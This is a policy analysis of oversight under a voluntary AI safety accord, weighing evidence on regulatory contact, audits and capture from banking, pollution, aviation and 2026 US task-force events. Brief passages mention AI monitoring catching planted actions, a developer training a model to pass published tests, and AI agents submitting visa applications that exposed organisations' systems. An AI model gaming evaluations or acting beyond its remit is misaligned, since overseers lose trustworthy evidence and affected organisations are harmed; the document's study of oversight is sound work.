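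The banks that received more attention from supervisors made less risky loans, had steadier results and coped better with downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. This is the best evidence in favour of intensive, continuing contact. But the supervisors were specialists who could read confidential records and order changes, and the study cannot show how the banks would have responded to the same hours of conversation without those powers. Silicon Valley Bank also received plenty of attention and still failed, so a benefit on average does not guarantee a benefit for a particular bank.

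The second study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), describes an experiment in Gujarat, the Indian state where the trial of pollution auditors also took place. The researchers arranged for the state regulator to double its inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. Those plants complied only slightly better than the others.

The extra inspections seem to have been poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected of polluting heavily. It visited some of these about ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The experiment spread the additional visits evenly, so inspectors spent much of their time at plants with modest violations, for which the regulator rarely imposed serious penalties. The study's model suggests that an inspection chosen by the regulator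 reduces pollution three times as much as one assigned at random.

The government can give each of the six AI companies that signed the commitments the same hour every quarter, but this finding suggests that it should also spend extra technical time on the company and the commitment with the worst evidence.

### Separating the four influences

The table lists what each programme contained. Most combined several influences, so a simple count of successes would be misleading.

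| Programme | Measurement | Outside checking | Legal threat | Senior contact | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU hate speech code to 2022 | Regular | Yes | Yes, but its force changed | Some | Large gains, then a partial decline |
| English salt targets, 2003–2010 | Regular | Yes | Yes | Some | Intake fell |
| Responsibility Deal | Patchy | Little | Weak | Regular | Intake fell more slowly |
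| Responsible Care to 2001 | Self-assessment | No | None in the programme | Regular, among chief executives | No fall in pollution; fewer accidents |
| US self-policing | By the company and inspectors | Varied | Varied | Not studied | More follow-through under surveillance |
| Extra attention for US banks | Regular | Increased | Constant | Probably increased | Less risk |
| Gujarat auditor trial | Constant | Made more independent | Constant | None | More truthful reports, less pollution |
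| Extra inspections in Gujarat | Increased | Increased | Constant | None | Slightly better compliance |

The evidence is strongest for outside checking, because the auditor trial changed how the checkers were chosen, paid and checked without changing the law. Together with the experiment on extra inspections, the trial shows that the benefit came from checks that were honest or well targeted, and that adding more checks did much less.

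The effect of measurement is harder to judge separately, because no programme in the table had outside checking without measurement; something has to be measured before anyone can check it. Responsible Care and the Responsibility Deal come closest to the opposite case. Companies in both measured their own performance with hardly any checking, and the results were disappointing. The European figures also suggest that even good measurement, with companies named in the published results, may not keep them at their best performance.

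A legal threat appears to help when it stays in the background and officials can carry it out. The salt programme and the banks both fit this pattern. But the threat never varied independently of other factors, except perhaps in Short and Toffel's study, where explicit threats were associated with worse results. Gujarat's regulator could close factories throughout both trials, so better auditing might have helped less without that power.

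No study in the table isolates the effect of senior contact. To do so, researchers would need to compare two groups of companies with the same promises, checks and penalties, in which only one group's leaders regularly met senior officials. The two programmes that relied most on contact between senior people had weak results, but they also had weak checks. A minister's attention may still make good evidence more effective by getting it in front of somebody who can spend money on a repair. This is the main argument for including senior people in the review, and the research neither supports it nor rules it out.

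### Six companies and a moving target

The task force could not settle the question by meeting only some of the signatories. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if senior meetings had no effect, the three companies that had them would all do better than the other three one time in 20. Even that result would therefore be only moderately convincing. The chemical industry study had more than 1,500 companies.

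A better experiment would randomise commitments instead of companies. The December deadlines produce 30 entries in a commitment register. Officials could set aside the urgent ones, replace them with less pressing items, and draw lots to send 15 entries to the senior meeting and leave the other 15 to technical staff. Companies might then complete 12 of the first group on time and six of the second. If the meetings made no difference, the chance of a gap at least that large in their favour would be about 3 per cent. This calculation treats the entries as independent, but entries from the same company are not. A chief executive who has just been asked about the auditor may also chase up the company's other commitments, which would make the meetings look less useful than they are.

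King and Lenox point out that voluntary programmes suffer from free riders, companies that enjoy the industry's better reputation while others do the work. In a group of only six, each company has more to lose from a disaster that damages them all, and the others can see more easily who is doing too little. A published verdict of "missed" would also be much harder to overlook among six famous companies than among 781 organisations. Reviews of AI companies might therefore work better than Responsible Care did. However, the six are racing each other, and a company that thinks it will lose the lead by being careful has a strong reason to leave caution to the others.

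AI changes quickly, which makes the older results less useful. Under the hate speech code, the removal rate took a little over two years to rise from 28 to 72 per cent. A typical leading AI model has recently held the top position for about 49 days, and at that pace the lead would change some 16 times in the same period. A chemical plant emits much the same substances from year to year, so a regulator can compare this year's reading with last year's. An AI company's monitoring, however, might catch 90 per cent of planted actions from one model and far fewer from the next, even if no one has neglected it.

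The measures for AI are also less settled. The organisations testing the hate speech code had legal definitions to work from, and Facebook still disputed nearly one notice in six. Officials assessing whether an AI model "behaves as intended" have no legal definition to work from, so they should expect more disagreement and leave time to resolve it.

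## Whether regular contact weakens independent scrutiny

Regular meetings can weaken scrutiny. An official who sees the same executives every quarter may come to trust them, need their help or hope to work for them, and may then accept an audit contract that an official who didn't know them would have rejected. The worst outcome is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry's influence causes a lasting shift in official decisions away from the public's interests and toward its own.

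People often use the word for any decision that a company likes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited. Someone who alleges capture has to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, in terms that an opponent could dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
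3. Show that the industry intended this move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Officials can be friendly with a company and agree with it without being captured. Suppose the task force extends a company's deadline for hiring its auditor to March. If every competent auditor is busy until then, the extension may serve the public, because a rushed contract would probably cover less. But if auditors are available and officials give way because the company has threatened to leave the accord, the decision meets all three conditions, and a pattern of such decisions would be capture.

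Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. So a slightly lenient review could be better than none.

| Route to capture | How it could begin in a review of AI companies | A decision that would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence for information | Only the company's engineers can explain its monitoring logs | Officials accept the explanation without a test |
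| Shared outlook | Officials hear the industry's arguments every month and its critics' once a year | Officials dismiss a critic's evidence without reading it |
| Career prospects | An official hopes to work for a developer or one of its investors | The official softens a verdict on a likely employer |
| Stake in success | Officials have told the public that the accord works | Officials mark an unfinished item "met" |

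### Relying on the company's engineers

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lacks the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. These employees helped certify the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

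The House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020), by its Democratic majority staff, found that Boeing had made the aircraft's MCAS software much more powerful during development. The FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know this when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they perceived undue pressure. The report also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

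An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary had been less critical in January 2020, judging the delegation system sound and recommending improvements. The two reports are partly compatible, because a company can deceive officials who have no wish to favour it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. The FAA managers who overruled their specialists are better evidence of capture, since they had the facts and sided with Boeing.

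Clayton's preferred model for AI carries a similar risk. According to El Cronista, he has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied German banks after regulators began to let them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The banks systematically underreported risk, especially those with the most to gain, and large banks benefited at the expense of small ones.

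### Coming to think like the industry

The law professor James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's collection, that regulators find an argument more persuasive when it comes from someone in their own group, someone of higher status or someone they know socially. This influence is less visible and doesn't require anyone to offer a bribe or a job. Kwak's idea is hard to test, because an official who gave in to status looks much the same from outside as one who was persuaded by a good argument.

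The best inside evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. The people Beim interviewed described staff who feared contradicting their superiors and managers who weakened findings by seeking consensus. Some thought that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one reported seeing regulatory capture within three weeks of starting the job.

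The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired Carmen Segarra in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs, and she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, officials discussed a deal that the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman had called legal but shady. After they met Goldman about the deal, a colleague worried that seeming critical would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future.

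The New York Fed rejected Segarra's account and said it had fired her in 2012 for poor performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. Her recordings cover one team at one bank, and she chose when to record. But they show how officials who depend on a company's openness can start avoiding questions that might threaten it. The accord's task force has even more reason to avoid such questions, because its companies can stop attending whenever they like.

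### Later jobs

The evidence against the revolving door, the movement of officials and executives between government and industry, is weaker than one might expect given how often critics of regulators blame it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used a rule under which federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same American banks, so differences between the banks could not explain differences between the supervisors.

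Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks repaid government assistance at a lower rate. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient to improve their job prospects. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. Their leniency would count as capture only if the banks had helped to bring it about.

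An ambitious official may also gain by being strict. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who later joined private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. Law firms value a reputation for winning hard cases. The paper also found signs of the opposite among some lawyers based in Washington. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

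SEC lawyers and patent examiners may differ partly because future employers can see the lawyers' work more easily. A law firm can read about an SEC lawyer's victories, while few people notice a lenient patent decision. If so, an official who negotiates privately with an AI company is at greater risk of becoming lenient than one whose verdicts are public.

### Promoting an industry while checking it

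Officials who want a policy to succeed may avoid looking closely at evidence that it hasn't. Trump has said he sees "tremendous self-policing" among the companies, CBS News reported. If the task force finds in February that half the companies have inadequate auditors, its members will have to contradict the president they report to.

The task force also has to promote the technology. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Asianet Newsable, its charter calls for addressing threats without overregulation that could stifle innovation. Clayton defends this dual role by comparing AI to aviation, where he says the country promoted both the industry and its safety. He draws the same lesson from his time at the SEC, which promoted both investment and investor protection.

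The history of aviation regulation is less reassuring. The FAA's founding law required it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people in May 1996, critics said the agency had been too easy on a fast-growing airline. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation that autumn, though mainly to remove the appearance of a conflict. Congress had gone further with nuclear power in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the commission both developed and regulated reactors.

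Neither change proves that combining the jobs causes accidents, and a task force that ignored AI's benefits could also make poor decisions. But safety reviewers should be able to report a finding and leave someone else to weigh it against the harm it might do to the industry.

### What officials learn through contact

Keeping officials away from companies has a drawback too. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied Australian nursing-home inspectors in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992). They found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with a particular home's problems and being reluctant to be tough were separate attitudes, though people usually group them together as capture. An inspector could sympathise with a home that was short of nurses and still mark it down. They found only limited effects of capture and concluded that it arose in particular situations, which needed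 particular remedies.

*Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) examined how nursing homes changed between inspections. Compliance improved where inspectors had made their disapproval clear but treated managers with respect. Homes did worse where inspectors had been hostile or had tolerated failures without criticising them. This supports regular contact in which officials are respectful but openly critical. However, the inspectors had legal standards to apply, and nursing homes have far less political influence than Google or Meta.

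Contact can also bring officials information that no inspection would find. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report near misses and other dangers, but many feared that the agency would use the reports to punish them. The next year NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and has since received more than two million reports.

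Clayton makes a similar argument for AI. MeriTalk reported that he told an interviewer dialogue with the companies had to be "candid and comprehensive" so that the government stayed informed. He also said that when officials learned of the visa applications submitted by Anthropic's agents, they immediately told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems. This is his own account, and it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would have acted without being told.

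The SEC has tried a voluntary arrangement of this kind. From 2004 it supervised large investment banks that agreed to let it examine their parent companies. Regular access gave staff useful information, but the SEC's inspector general reported in September 2008 that they had noticed numerous warning signs at Bear Stearns and done little to limit the bank's risks before it collapsed that March. The chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme the day after the report, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". He blamed the banks' freedom to withdraw, which had weakened the programme's authority.

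### Applying the test to the task force

Carpenter and Moss's test first requires a definition of the public interest that is open to dispute. For the accord, a reasonable definition is that officials should learn of serious failures early, have someone independent check the companies' controls, and treat all developers alike. People who think such checks slow useful technology can dispute this definition.

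The companies under review influenced the accord. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relays reporting by Gold, Zuckerberg discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at the state dinner. He then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang about principles that the main AI companies could accept, and sent other executives a draft before they met Trump. Huang helped to win their support.

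This partly satisfies the third condition, because the companies acted deliberately and successfully. It doesn't satisfy the second. No stricter draft by officials has become public, so there is no evidence that the companies weakened one. Trump already opposed binding rules, and some technology executives have asked for them. The companies may have given the president more safety promises than he would otherwise have sought.

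The secret framework for testing models is a stronger reason for suspicion. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials discussed it with companies at the White House on August 4 but did not plan to publish it. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

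Smaller developers had a further complaint. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework, though Forlini's list may cover the wider event. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers needed to run them. Those developers avoid a review, but some fear that customers will choose closed models that look "government-approved". Officials also reportedly have a non-public list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful models.

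Favouring large companies in this way would be capture if those companies had sought it. But officials may have a security reason for keeping some tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test. That does not justify withholding the participants' names or the rules for deciding which models qualify. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four government bodies on September 1 to obtain the framework. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's claim that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products. The claim overstates the public evidence, because the order creating the framework says it is not a licensing requirement.

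Government purchases give officials another reason to go easy on a company. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, has won more than $8 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'*. Musk also helps lead a Pentagon advisory panel on future warfare, and three watchdog groups have sued over its closed meetings. Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, works for the Pentagon. A department that depends on a company's rockets may hesitate to embarrass it over a late audit, though no one has reported this happening.

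Conflicts of role also affect the task force's own research. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Clayton said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist, will lead its risk study. A technology investor may understand the subject well but may also profit from a favourable answer. Publishing his relevant holdings with the study would let readers take this into account.

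Andrew Ferguson leads the task force's committee on law enforcement while the FTC, which he chairs, investigates some of the same companies. This could make companies guarded in meetings and pressure him to slow an investigation to protect the accord. Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). That suggests he is alert to one form of capture, but the same concern could make him too suspicious of a safety rule that large companies support.

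The FTC's conduct so far is the best evidence against capture. In mid-October, about two weeks after confirming its inquiry, it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. An agency under the companies' control would be unlikely to start this way. Still, investigators can issue subpoenas and later settle on easy terms, so the outcome will be better evidence.

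In the CNBC interview summarised by Choi (최), Clayton also promised to hold the companies to their word and warned them to behave properly if they want to survive. A warning takes little effort, so this is weaker evidence against capture than the subpoenas. The December 3 deadlines also count slightly against capture, because the promises they replaced had no dates.

The evidence shows a serious risk of capture but does not prove that capture has occurred. Companies helped write the promises, and officials have several reasons to be lenient, but nobody has shown that officials changed a decision at the companies' request and against the public interest. Stronger evidence would be, for example, an email from a company asking officials to remove access to logs from a draft audit standard, followed by a new draft without it.

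### Favouring allies and punishing critics

Officials can also abuse their contact with companies for political ends. They might excuse a missed deadline by a company that praises the president, or apply an obscure rule to one that criticises him. This differs from capture because the industry doesn't control the decision, but it can damage safety just as badly, since companies learn that their political loyalty matters more than their safety controls.

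The dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude shows that this danger is real. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. She wrote that, according to the Pentagon's own records, it had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because of the company's "hostile manner through the press". Gold and Cole (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to 'punish' Anthropic*, also quote Michael, who defended the Pentagon's position that month by saying that a company with a different policy preference built into its model would "pollute the supply chain".

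Lin made her decision permanent in August, ruling that officials had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called their conduct "unlawful retaliation". She noted that other agencies had kept working with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her order left the government free to choose another supplier lawfully, according to International Business Times' *Judge Rules Pentagon Illegally Punished AI Firm Anthropic*.

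The government has a partial answer in the appeals court ruling that upheld its other designation of the company. Eastman (2026), writing for a conservative legal blog in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, says the central point is that the Pentagon is free not to rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The answer is only partial because a government can have a legitimate worry about a supplier and still punish it unlawfully for speaking out.

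Michael now leads the task force's work on incident reporting, so Anthropic has to send early warnings about its failures to a system run by an official who publicly argued for restricting the company. He may handle them fairly, but a company in this position has a reason to report as little as possible, and the other five companies will have noticed this.

The FTC is less protected from political pressure than it once was. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the law that let a president remove its commissioners only for specified reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Trump can now dismiss Ferguson for refusing to pursue a company or pursuing one too hard. No evidence has emerged that Trump threatened to do so over AI.

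Companies also have reasons to seek political favour. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an openly critical article, points to technology companies' donations toward Trump's ballroom and their need for government contracts. It predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. Such investigations could expose favouritism or be used to punish companies for working with Trump. In either case, a dated record of what each company did and how officials responded would be the best protection for a company that had behaved properly.

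### Safeguards and their costs

Rotating staff keeps one official from spending years with the same company. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited that factory before. Familiarity is a plausible reason, though some factories may have improved since the earlier audit.

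Rotating reviewers means losing knowledge of each developer's systems. The task force could change the lead technical reviewer for each company every year and keep one colleague in place to explain the history. This would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole team, although that colleague could pass on a lenient view as well as the facts.

Separating reviewers from enforcers makes it easier for companies to speak openly. Aviation reporting under NASA suggests that people report more to a body that can't punish them. The simplest change would be for Ferguson to stay out of progress meetings with individual companies. With complete separation, however, reviewers could learn of a serious violation and not tell the people able to act on it. A written rule should therefore list what they must pass on, such as concealment of an incident, and by when. The rule would also limit political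 choice, since officials would have to refer an ally's violation on the same terms as a critic's.

Publishing each company's status would let outsiders see any unequal treatment. There is also good evidence that publicity affects companies. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases that the American workplace safety regulator issued about large penalties. After a release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 per cent fewer violations. Johnson estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same effect. Those releases concerned penalties for breaking the law, so a verdict of "partly met" on a voluntary promise would probably have less effect. Publication may also make companies more guarded in meetings.

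Ian Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group to the meetings, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right to go to court. Other groups could compete to replace it, so the company could not escape scrutiny by winning over one group. Their case was largely theoretical, but there is some evidence from workplace safety. Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, found that unionised American factories were inspected more often and more thoroughly and paid higher penalties, probably because unions helped workers use their legal rights.

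Tripartism would be difficult with frontier AI. The participating group would need security clearance and would have to protect trade secrets, which would limit what it could tell the public. A group that opposed AI development altogether might also make companies stop sharing anything. And the White House could choose a friendly group and claim that the public was represented. Hindustan Times reported that Trump said in September he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members. Such a committee would be more credible if Congress or an outside scientific body chose some of its members and the committee could publish a dissent.

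Limits on later employment address the most obvious personal conflicts. Senior examiners who have recently supervised an American bank cannot take paid work from it for a year. A similar rule for AI reviewers could cover the six companies and their main investors, but it would make recruitment harder. People able to judge a frontier model can earn far more in industry and may not accept a year's wait to work there. The study of SEC lawyers also suggests that the prospect of a later job can encourage rigour. A one-year limit is a reasonable compromise, but with a lifetime ban, the harm from losing good reviewers would probably outweigh the benefit of preventing bad decisions.

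The task force also needs someone to audit its verdicts. Suppose officials have marked six of the 30 entries for the first deadlines too generously, and an outside team re-marks a random sample of the 30. The chance that the sample would include none of those six is about 23 per cent if the team re-marks six entries, and about 3 per cent if it re-marks 12. The team should see the evidence before it sees the official verdicts, so that it isn't tempted to agree with them.

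The Government Accountability Office could do this audit for Congress, but it may struggle to obtain the records. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for information about his energy task force, and a court dismissed the case because the office's head lacked standing. The AI task force could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing to the audit in advance. The companies would have to let another group see confidential material, and technical staff would lose perhaps a few days each quarter.

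Publication and an outside audit deserve priority because they guard against both leniency and political punishment. Rotation and employment limits do little about an official who follows political orders. A public-interest participant could help with both problems, but choosing the participant would take longer than the task force's first 120 days.

### Warning signs

Outsiders will rarely see an official give in to a company, but they can watch for odd decisions. Most of these could have an innocent explanation, so each one needs a follow-up question.

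| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Officials move a deadline without giving reasons | Auditors are scarce | The written reason, and whether all six companies got the same extension |
| Officials close an item on a self-report | The item is trivial | The document or test result behind it |
| A promise becomes vaguer in a later document | The first wording was impractical | Both drafts, and who asked for the change |
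| No company ever gets a verdict of "missed" | Every company is doing well | An outside re-marking of some entries |
| Critics and smaller developers stop getting meetings | Officials are short of time | A public list of meetings |
| A reviewer joins a company under review | It is a normal career move | An audit of that reviewer's past verdicts on the company |
| A company faces a sanction soon after criticising the government | Officials found new evidence | Proof that the evidence came before the criticism |

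The board committees could provide an early example of weakened scrutiny. The companies promised only to aim for a meeting by January 31, and it would be a warning sign if officials treated that commitment as complete when no meeting had taken place.

Patterns across companies are more informative than single decisions. If officials granted three extensions at random among six companies, the chance that all three would go to the same company would be 1 in 36. Officials don't choose at random, and one company may have the worst problems. In that case, officials should be able to produce reasons written at the time of each decision and show that another company with the same problem would have received the same answer.
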